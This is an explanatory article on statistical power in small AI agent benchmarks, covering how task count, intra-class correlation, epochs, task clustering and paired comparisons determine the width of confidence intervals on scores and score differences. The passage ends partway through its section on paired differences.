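# Statistical power in small AI evaluations: how task count, intra-class correlation and the minimum interesting effect set what a benchmark comparison can resolve

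## What a benchmark score estimates

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. Evaluators usually report the share of tasks a system completed, and they compare two systems by comparing these shares. Statistical power is the chance that such a comparison detects a real difference. With thousands of tasks, power is a concern only for very small differences, but many benchmarks for agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step jobs) are far smaller. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter with an inventory of public benchmarks, lists 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line work, 40 in the cybersecurity benchmark CyBench, and 20 in PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers.

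Rerunning existing tasks is easier and faster than writing and checking new ones, so evaluators with few tasks often run each one many times, hoping for a more precise result. Whether this works depends on the number of tasks, how closely repeated runs of the same task agree, and how small a difference the evaluators need to detect.

### Tasks, epochs and success probabilities

A task is one problem or scenario, which the system either passes or fails unless stated otherwise. An epoch is one repeated run of the same system on the same task, although in machine learning the word more often means a pass over the training data. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) notes that Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, has an *epochs* setting for repeated runs. A benchmark with $n$ tasks and $K$ epochs per task produces $nK$ results.

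Those results can differ even when the system and the task stay the same. A language model picks its words partly at random, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists further causes outside the model: tools that fail, web services that respond slowly or limit requests, timeouts, and graders that match answers loosely. For each task $i$, let $p_i$ be the system's success probability, the share of epochs it would pass if the task were repeated indefinitely. Nobody can observe $p_i$ directly. An agent with $p_i = 0.8$ passes five epochs out of five about a third of the time, so passing all five does not establish that $p_i = 1$.

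The score is the average of the observed pass rates:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat p_i, \qquad \hat p_i = \frac{\text{passes on task } i}{K}.$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the result on each task as its true mean (here $p_i$) plus a random part that averages zero. Averaging over more epochs shrinks the random part, so the score approaches the average of $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, which covers only the $n$ tasks in the benchmark.

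The argument assumes that the epochs on a task are independent given $p_i$. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that caching by the model's provider, or drift in its service over time, would break this assumption. They ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems and had nothing in place to check for caching or drift.

### New tasks, or exactly these tasks

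An evaluator may want to know how a system would do on new tasks of the same kind, or only how it does on the benchmark's own tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls performance on the benchmark's own items "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential items similar to them "generalized accuracy". An evaluator estimating generalized accuracy treats the benchmark as a sample from a wider task population, while one measuring benchmark accuracy treats it as a fixed task set.

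The same average can serve as the estimate in both cases, but its uncertainty differs. Suppose a system gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and would give identical answers every time. Its score on those 100 questions has no uncertainty, but its count on other sets of 100 questions from the same population would vary, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$ questions. Wang (2025) uses this example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, adding a rival system that gets 52 right, to show that the rival is not reliably better even though both systems answer deterministically.

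Run-to-run noise therefore adds uncertainty under both readings, while the sampling of tasks adds uncertainty only when the score is meant to estimate accuracy on the task population. Extra epochs reduce only the run-to-run noise. NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the work by Keller and colleagues, plots both kinds of interval for GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark. The intervals for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the task population, are wider, and some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the population.

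Wang allows the fixed-set reading when the specific questions are the point, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a list of important open problems. Otherwise, Wang wants the uncertainty to include the chance in which questions were drawn. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the textbook, also holds that people almost never care about the particular items. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, accepts the fixed set as the target in more cases, namely reporting performance on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, and auditing an item bank. A repeat of such an evaluation would use the same problems, so Ye does not count their spread in difficulty as sampling noise.

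The disagreement is over the most common case, comparing two models on one published benchmark, and which side is right depends on how the reader will use the result. Wang is right for readers choosing an agent for their own work, because they will give it tasks that are not on the benchmark. A claim about which model leads on the benchmark as published needs only the fixed set of tasks.

The population reading also has a weakness, because hardly anybody draws benchmark tasks at random. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out conditions under which a test score supports inference to new cases. One is that the test data are a random sample from an underlying population, or meet some substitute condition, such as stationarity for time series. Zhou and colleagues took the 100 most recent free problems on the programming site LeetCode, one of which later dropped out. They call the population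 reading of their data an idealisation and report both readings.

Other benchmark builders choose tasks deliberately. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) picked 50 of 295 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work, by searching for the subset that best reproduced the score patterns of nine agent configurations on the full set. They then repeated the selection with each configuration left out in turn. The 50-task score missed the left-out configuration's full score by 2.16 percentage points on average, against 4.02 for a baseline that sampled tasks at random across difficulty levels. The same method missed by 4.36 points with 49 tasks and 4.21 with 51, so the smaller error at 50 was probably partly luck. The usual formulas for a random sample do not describe a subset chosen this way, because intervals built on them account for chance variation in a random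 draw but not for bias in how the tasks were chosen.

### Standard errors, intervals and tests

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance of the values from their mean. For a single pass/fail result with success probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

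The standard error of a score is its standard deviation over imagined repeats of the whole evaluation. Each repeat uses a new sample of tasks if the score estimates performance on the task population, or reruns the same tasks if it estimates performance on the fixed task set.

A 95% confidence interval is a range, usually the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations. For the system that got 50 of 100 questions right, the standard error is 5 percentage points when estimating its score on the whole population of questions, so the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. If the goal is only to estimate its score on the fixed set, the interval has zero width because the system always gives the same answers.

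To test whether two systems differ, an evaluator assumes they are equally good and calculates how likely a gap at least as large as the observed one would be. The significance level is the false alarm rate the evaluator accepts. It is conventionally 5%, which means that one in twenty comparisons between equally good systems will wrongly show a difference. Power is the probability that the test detects a true difference of a given size, which the evaluator must choose beforehand. The usual target is 80%. A test with 20% power misses four in five real differences of that size, so two systems may still differ by that much even when the test detects no difference.

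### Between-task variance, within-task variance and the ICC

Two invented agents show the extremes of how repeated runs can behave. Each attempts five tasks for four epochs, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The all-or-nothing agent always passes a task or always fails it:

| Task | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | $p_i$ | $p_i(1-p_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
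| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin-flip agent has an even chance on every task:

| Task | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | $p_i$ | $p_i(1-p_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
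| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Between-task variance, $\sigma_b^2$, is the variance of the success probabilities $p_i$ from task to task. Within-task variance, $\sigma_w^2$, is the variance between epochs on one task, averaged over tasks, which for pass/fail results is the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$. The intra-class correlation, or ICC, is the between-task share of the total:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

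The all-or-nothing agent has $\sigma_b^2 = 0.24$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0$, so its ICC is 1. A fifth epoch would add no information to the table, but a sixth task would. The coin-flip agent has $\sigma_b^2 = 0$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.25$, so its ICC is 0, and another epoch on an old task is as informative as a first epoch on a new one. Ye discusses a case similar to the all-or-nothing agent, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Its score on the fixed set has no sampling noise, but an interval calibrated for the task population is still wide.

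For pass/fail results the two variances add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. ($\sigma_b^2$ is the mean of $p_i^2$ minus $\bar p^2$, and $\sigma_w^2$ is $\bar p$ minus the mean of $p_i^2$, so the mean of $p_i^2$ cancels in the sum.) The ICC gives the split between them, so two sets of questions with the same average success probability have the same total variance but can have different ICCs. NIST reports that a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", two parts of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, but the models were more consistent from run to run and varied more from question to question on the penguin questions than on Formal Fallacies.

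Chance alone can make pass rates differ between equally difficult tasks, which complicates estimating the ICC from real results. The coin-flip agent, for example, passed task B three times and task D once. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the estimated within-task variance divided by $K$ from the variance of the observed pass rates. On the coin-flip table, this gives a slightly negative estimate of $\sigma_b^2$, which in practice means zero. Mustahsan and colleagues don't make this subtraction. That hardly matters with the 64 epochs per question they mostly ran, but it would with three or four.

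Real agents can come close to either always passing or always failing each task. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, five times on their 50 OSWorld tasks. It earned full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on the other six in none. If full credit counts as a pass, the corrected estimate of the ICC is about 0.93.

Mustahsan and colleagues use the ICC to grade an evaluation's stability, rating 0.75 and above as good reliability and anything under 0.5 as poor. These grades can mislead readers about what a benchmark can resolve. An agent that passes every task 95% of the time has an ICC of 0 because its pass rate is the same on every task, but few people would call it erratic.

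The ICC also depends on how the evaluator runs the system. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true/false questions with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives $\sigma_b^2 = 1/12$, $\sigma_w^2 = 1/6$ and an ICC of one third. If the evaluator sets the model's sampling temperature (which controls how randomly it picks words) to zero, the model always gives its likelier answer. Every $p_i$ then rounds to 0 or 1, which raises the ICC to 1 but leaves the average score unchanged.

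### The running example

Suppose two agents, A and B, both score near 50% on a benchmark of 50 tasks. Each has an ICC of 0.7, and the evaluator can run 1 to 10 epochs per task. A score of 50% makes the total variance 0.25, so for each agent $\sigma_b^2 = 0.175$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.075$. An agent would have these values if it always passed 35% of tasks, always failed 35%, and had an even chance on the other 30%, though many smoother distributions would also produce them.

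These are ordinary numbers. Fifty tasks is between the sizes of CyBench and Terminal-Bench. Zhou and colleagues found a median ICC of 0.744 among the 14 models they pooled. On about 80% of the problems, these models either passed all five runs or failed all five. Mustahsan and colleagues found ICCs from 0.30 to 0.77 for agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tool use, so 0.7 is towards the upper end of that range.

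If A and B each have an ICC of 0.7, they might succeed on the same half of the benchmark or on opposite halves. The overlap in the tasks they pass doesn't affect either agent's own score, but it strongly affects the precision of the difference between their scores.

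## The interval around one score

Agent A from the running example scored near 50% on 50 tasks. An interval for its average on the task population has to cover both the choice of tasks and the run-to-run noise. By the law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, their contributions to the variance of a task's pass rate $\hat p_i$ add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_i) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat p_i \mid p_i]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_i \mid p_i)\big] = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}.$$

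The expected pass rate on a task is $p_i$ itself, and the variance of $p_i$ from task to task is $\sigma_b^2$. The average of $K$ independent pass/fail results has variance $p_i(1-p_i)/K$ around $p_i$, and the mean of that over tasks is $\sigma_w^2/K$. The score averages $n$ such pass rates, so with independently drawn tasks its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right).$$

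Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding epochs shrinks only the within-task term. Miller therefore derives the rule of stopping once $\sigma_w^2/K$ is much smaller than $\sigma_b^2$, because further epochs then hardly change the standard error.

For agent A, $\sigma_b^2 = 0.175$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.075$. With one epoch per task, the variance of the score is $0.25/50 = 0.005$, so the standard error is 7.1 percentage points and the 95% interval is ±13.9 points. Ten epochs per task narrow the interval to ±11.8 points, and unlimited epochs would narrow it to ±11.6. Running 100 tasks once each would give ±9.8. Adding 50 tasks, which takes only 50 more runs, therefore narrows the interval more than any number of extra epochs on the original 50.

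### The design effect

Write $\sigma^2$ for the total variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2$. Then $\sigma_b^2 = \rho\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_w^2 = (1-\rho)\sigma^2$, and the variance of the score becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{nK}\,\big[1 + (K-1)\rho\big].$$

The fraction in front is the variance the score would have if all $nK$ results were independent. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which that assumption understates the variance.

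The design effect comes from survey sampling. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, credit Leslie Kish with coining the term in 1965. It is the ratio of an estimate's variance under a complex sampling design to its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Survey teams save on travel by interviewing several households in each of a limited number of districts. Households in the same district tend to resemble each other, so ten interviews there provide less information than ten spread across the country. In a benchmark, each task is like a district, and its epochs are like the households in it.

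*Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, 1975) contains a short derivation that does not need the law of total variance. If $K$ variables have equal variances and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their sum is $K + K(K-1)\rho$ times the variance of one of them. If they were independent, it would be $K$ times, so correlation multiplies the variance of the sum by $1 + (K-1)\rho$. *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) uses a model in which every observation has the same variance $\sigma^2$ and any two observations from one cluster have covariance $\rho\sigma^2$. Pass/fail runs on randomly drawn tasks fit this model exactly, because two runs of the same task have covariance $\sigma_b^2 = \rho\sigma^2$.

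Benchmarks differ from surveys mainly in the size of $\rho$. Kalton and colleagues describe values near zero for many household variables and 0.03 to 0.05 for others. In trials that randomise whole groups of students, most values lie between 0.00 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. Interviewing 17 households per district at $\rho = 0.05$ gives a design effect of 1.8. Running 17 epochs per task at the running example's $\rho = 0.7$ gives a design effect of 12.2.

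Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of observations, which is how many independent runs would be equally precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nK}{1+(K-1)\rho} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{n}{\rho} \quad \text{as } K \to \infty.$$

Agent A's 500 runs, ten on each of 50 tasks, have a design effect of 7.3, so they are as precise as about 68 tasks run once. Unlimited runs per task would raise this to $50/0.7$, or about 71. Repeating tasks can therefore reduce the variance by a factor of at most $1/\rho$, which Zhou and colleagues write as $1 + \sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$ and call the variance ceiling. For agent A the ceiling is 1.43, so repetition can remove at most 30% of the variance and 16% of the interval's width.

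Pooling the 500 runs and treating them as independent results gives an interval of $1.96\sqrt{0.25/500}$, or ±4.4 points. That would be correct for 500 different tasks run once each, but for 50 tasks it is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{7.3} = 2.7$. By the normal approximation, an interval of that width would contain A's true average on the task population only about 53% of the time, instead of 95%. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals from pooled runs were too narrow by a median factor of 2.05 on their programming problems, close to the 1.99 predicted from the median ICC and five runs per problem.

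Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the pooled formula as the standard error of an agent's accuracy and conclude that five or more trials substantially stabilise the estimate. Their own run of GPT-4o with web search averaged 22.7% over 64 trials on each of 53 GAIA questions. The pooled formula would give that average an interval of ±1.4 points, but they report ±8.7, which is close to what the variation between question averages implies. They evidently calculated their results with a different and better method.

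The table below lists half-widths of the 95% interval, in percentage points, for an agent that scores 50%. The interval is for the agent's average score on the task population.

| Tasks ($n$) | ICC ($\rho$) | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | Unlimited epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 | 21.9 | 14.5 | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 21.9 | 19.1 | 18.7 | 18.3 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 21.9 | 21.0 | 20.9 | 20.8 |
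| 50 | 0.3 | 13.9 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 13.9 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 13.9 | 13.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

With one epoch, the ICC makes no difference because the total variance is 0.25 however it splits between and within tasks. These figures use the normal approximation, which is less accurate at 20 tasks than at 100.

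Running several epochs is worthwhile when the ICC is low. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ICC is one third, and the variance with $K$ epochs is $(1 + 2/K)/3$ of the variance with one. Two epochs cut the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. No number of epochs can cut it by more than two thirds, and four epochs achieve three quarters of that maximum reduction.

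### More tasks or more epochs

Suppose the evaluator can afford a fixed number of runs, $B = nK$, and has plenty of tasks to choose from. Substituting $B$ into the variance formula gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{B}.$$

The within-task term is the same for every split of the budget, so the standard error is smallest with as many tasks as possible, each run once. Mustahsan and colleagues illustrate this with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Four trials on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 trials on each of 10. By the same formula, one trial on each of 400 tasks would lower it by a further 47%.

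*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared such plans on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. About 80% of the variance came from differences between questions. Making every call three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that first added questions and, when those ran out, varied the prompt's wording. If repeats added no information, using a third as many questions would multiply the standard error by $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, so the lost questions alone could account for the lower end of that range.

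*Position* (2025), which argues for grounding evaluations in a theory of capability, recommends spending the budget on as many questions as possible, except that each question should have at least three rephrasings so that the evaluator can estimate how much the wording matters. It advises against also repeating the identical prompt to reduce noise, since that noise averages out over many questions.

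The calculation changes when tasks cost money. Writing and checking an agent task can take days, whereas another run may cost a few dollars. Let $c_p$ be the cost of adding a task and $c_g$ the cost of one run. A budget $C$ then pays for $n = C/(c_p + Kc_g)$ tasks, and the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right)(c_p + Kc_g).$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on $K$. One of them, $K\sigma_b^2c_g$, grows with the number of epochs, and the other, $\sigma_w^2c_p/K$, shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which is at

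$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}} = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_g}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

Zhou and colleagues give the formula in terms of variances, and Kalton and colleagues give it in terms of $\rho$, for choosing how many households to interview per district. In Kalton and colleagues' example, a new district costs 16 times as much as another household and $\rho$ is 0.05, so it is best to interview about 17 households per district. With the same cost ratio and agent A's ICC of 0.7, the best number of epochs is 2.6.

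If a new task costs as much as 100 runs, $K^*$ for agent A rises to 6.5. A budget worth 5,000 runs then buys about 50 tasks with one epoch each, for an interval of ±13.9 points, or 47 tasks with six epochs each, for ±12.4. Three epochs would give ±12.6, ten would give ±12.4 and twenty ±12.8, so the number of epochs hardly matters as long as the evaluator runs more than one.

The formula is less reliable for deciding whether to repeat at all. Zhou and colleagues set $K^*$ to 1 and conclude that repetition becomes worthwhile on their benchmark once a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. But epochs come in whole numbers, and two epochs beat one only when the square of $K^*$ exceeds 2. With their variances, a problem must cost more than about seven runs to meet that condition. For agent A, the threshold is 4.7 runs.

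Counting only a cost per task and a cost per run is also a simplification. Survey planners have used fuller models since at least 1953, when Hansen, Hurwitz and Madow separated out the cost of travel between districts (*Household Sample Surveys in Developing and Transition Countries*). In AI evaluation, the main complication is that the tasks in a published benchmark already exist, so using one more costs only the run. The evaluator should therefore run every existing task once before running any twice. After that, the cost formula applies to the choice between writing new tasks and repeating old ones.

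### When tasks are related

So far $n$ has been the number of independent tasks. Many benchmarks contain families of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage of text or several bugs in one codebase. An agent that cannot build the codebase will fail every task that depends on it, so the benchmark has fewer independent tasks than total tasks.

Miller handles this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. Let $D_c$ be the sum, over all questions in family $c$, of how far each question's score lies above or below the overall average. The clustered standard error comes from squaring these family sums:

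$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

The naive formula squares each question's deviation from the average separately, while the clustered formula sums the deviations within each family before squaring. When scores on related questions tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations add up and the clustered standard error is larger. When scores within a family are uncorrelated, the deviations partly cancel and the two formulas give roughly the same result. If all questions in a family always get the same score, each family counts as one observation.

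Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 maths problems translated into ten languages. The last column shows the effective number of questions, which is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Families | Clustered SE ÷ naive SE | Effective questions |
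|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

The square of the ratio is a design effect, so rearranging Kish's formula gives the average correlation within families as (design effect − 1) / (family size − 1). The result is about 0.28 for MGSM, 0.09 for RACE-H and 0.54 for DROP. The DROP figure is probably too high if some passages have many more questions than others, because large families contribute more than their share of related pairs. Kalton and colleagues correct for this by replacing the average cluster size with $\sum b^2 / \sum b$, where $b$ is the size of each cluster. For clusters of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households, this raises the size used in the formula from 20 to 26. The same correction helps when crashed runs leave some tasks with fewer epochs.

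Correlation between tasks can severely reduce the precision of a small benchmark. Suppose the 50 tasks of the running example come from ten codebases, five tasks from each, and single results on two tasks from the same codebase have a correlation of 0.3. With one epoch, the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$, so the 50 tasks give about as much precision as 23 independent ones, and the interval widens from ±13.9 points to ±20.6. Unlimited epochs would narrow it only to ±19.1, because repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty from which codebases the benchmark happens to include.

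Clustering by task also corrects the pooling error, because the epochs of a task form a family too. Alternatively, the evaluator can average the epochs on each task and calculate the standard error from the $n$ averages, which gives almost the same result. If the tasks also form families, clustering by family accounts for both kinds of dependence.

### Lowering the temperature

Within-task variance comes largely from random word choice. Miller advises against removing it by setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature.

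In the example with evenly spread success probabilities, setting the temperature to zero removes the within-task variance of 1/6 but raises the between-task variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays at 1/4, so an evaluator who runs each task once gains no precision. An evaluator who planned to run many epochs loses precision, because repetition can average out only the within-task variance. On 50 tasks, the narrowest attainable interval widens from ±8.0 points to ±13.9.

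The average can shift as well. In Miller's second case, success probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. The model's more likely answer is correct on three quarters of these questions, so a temperature of zero raises its expected score from 67% to 75%. The between-task variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The total variance falls a little, from 0.222 to 0.188, but the interval is now centred on the score of a system that behaves differently.

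On some tests, the evaluator can remove the within-task variance without this side effect. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with its first token (the unit of text it produces at each step), the evaluator can use the probability the model assigned to the correct option as the score. This probability is $p_i$ itself, so one reading per question is as precise as running unlimited epochs. This method does not work when the model reasons before answering, which rules out almost every agent benchmark.

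### Estimating the ICC

An evaluator who wants to know in advance what more epochs would buy needs separate estimates of $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. With $K$ epochs per task, the unbiased estimate of the within-task variance is

$$\hat\sigma_w^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i).$$

The factor $K/(K-1)$ corrects for results lying closer to their own average than to the true $p_i$. One epoch is not enough, because a single result per task cannot distinguish a task the agent always passes from one it passes half the time. With $K = 1$, every $\hat p_i$ is 0 or 1, so $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ is always zero and the factor is undefined.

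The sample variance of the observed pass rates, $s^2(\hat p)$, estimates $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/K$, so the between-task variance needs the subtraction that Zhou and colleagues make:

$$\hat\sigma_b^2 = s^2(\hat p) - \frac{\hat\sigma_w^2}{K}, \qquad \hat\rho = \frac{\hat\sigma_b^2}{\hat\sigma_b^2 + \hat\sigma_w^2}.$$

Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks twice. It passes 21 tasks both times, fails 21 both times and passes the other eight once. Each of those eight contributes $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$ to the sum, so $\hat\sigma_w^2 = 8 \times 0.5/50 = 0.08$. The pass rates have a sample variance of 0.214. Subtracting $\hat\sigma_w^2/2 = 0.04$ leaves $\hat\sigma_b^2 = 0.174$ and an ICC of 0.69. Without the subtraction, the ICC would be 0.73.

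The error is larger when the ICC is lower and shrinks with more trials. This may explain why the ICC reported by Mustahsan and colleagues, who leave out the subtraction, falls as trials increase. For GPT-4o with web search on the easiest GAIA questions, it drops from 0.648 with two trials to 0.614 with four and 0.561 with 64. They attribute the decline to regression to the mean, but if the true ICC is 0.56, the missing subtraction alone would produce about 0.64 with two trials and 0.60 with four. The match is less close on the 26 hardest questions, where the agent passed only 6.6% of trials.

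The subtraction is only for estimating the ICC. For the standard error of the score, the evaluator should use $\sqrt{s^2(\hat p)/n}$ without the subtraction, because the leftover noise is part of the score's uncertainty. In the 50-task example this gives ±12.8 points. The formula also works with one epoch, so an evaluator who only wants an interval for the task population does not need to run any task more than once.

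Two or three runs of each problem are usually enough for a rough estimate of the ICC. Zhou and colleagues estimated it from two or three runs on half of their problems and compared it with the ICC from the other half. The two differed by 0.09 to 0.11 on average. The average difference was still 0.08 when they used all five runs on both halves, so most of the error came from having only about 50 problems in each half.

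### When only these tasks matter

If the evaluator only wants the agent's average on the 50 tasks in the benchmark, the between-task term drops out of the variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score} \mid \text{these tasks}) = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}.$$

Adding epochs keeps narrowing this interval toward zero. Agent A's interval is ±7.6 points with one epoch, ±3.4 with five and ±2.4 with ten, and every fourfold increase in epochs halves it. A high ICC, which made repetition nearly useless for the task population, makes this interval narrow even with one epoch. The evaluator still needs at least two epochs to calculate it, because one epoch gives no estimate of $\sigma_w^2$.

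The pooled interval of ±4.4 points is also wrong for this purpose, but here it is too wide. It includes differences in task difficulty as noise, which widens it by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$, or 1.8 for agent A. Zhou and colleagues measured a median factor of 1.96.

An evaluator who cannot run the whole benchmark might run a random subset to estimate the average over all of it. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the variance for a design of this kind. When the evaluator runs $M$ of $N_0$ items, the variance between items is multiplied by $(1 - M/N_0)/M$, which reaches zero when $M = N_0$. Survey statisticians call $1 - M/N_0$ the finite population correction. This correction is a strong reason to cover every task before repeating any. For agent A, 50 runs spread over all 50 tasks give ±7.6 points, while two runs on each of 25 randomly chosen tasks give ±14.0.

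## The interval around a difference between two systems

Suppose agent B scores six points higher than agent A on the 50 tasks of the running example, with one epoch per task. The simplest way to judge the gap is to combine the two standard errors:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}.$$

Each agent's standard error is 7.1 points, so the standard error of the difference is 10 points and the 95% interval is ±19.6 points. This calculation is right if A and B attempted separate random samples of tasks, and it is the only one available to a reader who has two published scores and no task-level results.

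If both agents attempted the same 50 tasks, the calculation leaves out useful information. Wang illustrates this with two exams. If A gets 50% on this year's exam and B gets 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the gap, so the same ten points are stronger evidence that B is better. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, likewise advises comparing outcomes item by item.

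### The variance of a paired difference

The paired difference on task $i$ is $D_i = \hat p_{A,i} - \hat p_{B,i}$. The average of the $D_i$ equals the difference between the two scores, so pairing leaves the estimate alone and changes only its standard error. The law of total variance splits the variance of $D_i$ as it did for a single pass rate:

$$\operatorname{Var}(D_i) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_{A,i} - p_{B,i})}_{\tau^2} + \frac{\sigma_{wA}^2 + \sigma_{wB}^2}{K}.$$

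The difference variance, $\tau^2$, measures how much the true gap between the agents varies from task to task. The two noise terms add, although the pass rates are subtracted, because a lucky run by A says nothing about whether B will be lucky on that task. Averaging over $n$ independent tasks gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma_{wA}^2 + \sigma_{wB}^2}{K}\right).$$

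Miller derives the same formula, with $\omega^2$ in place of $\tau^2$ and a separate number of epochs for each system. Expanding $\tau^2$ shows what pairing removes:

$$\tau^2 = \sigma_{bA}^2 + \sigma_{bB}^2 - 2\operatorname{Cov}(p_A, p_B).$$

The unpaired variance is the paired variance without the covariance term. If a hard task lowers both agents' success probabilities by 0.3, the gap between them on that task doesn't change, so shared difficulty cancels in the paired difference, though run-to-run noise remains.

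Miller illustrates the saving with two models that have no run-to-run noise and whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Their variances of 1/12 add up to 1/6, and their covariance is 1/24. Subtracting the covariance twice leaves 1/12, so pairing halves the variance. (Miller gives the result as 1/9, a reduction of one third, which is an arithmetic slip.)

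Pairing can also widen the interval. If A tends to pass the tasks that B fails, the covariance is negative and $\tau^2$ exceeds the sum of the two between-task variances. If the running example's agents had a correlation of −1, the most extreme case, the correct single-epoch standard error would be the paired figure of 13 points, and the unpaired figure of 10 points would be too small.

### The correlation that limits epochs

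Extra epochs shrink only the noise term, as before. How much that helps now depends on the ICC of the differences, which is the share of the single-epoch variance that repetition cannot remove:

$$\rho_D = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_{wA}^2 + \sigma_{wB}^2}.$$

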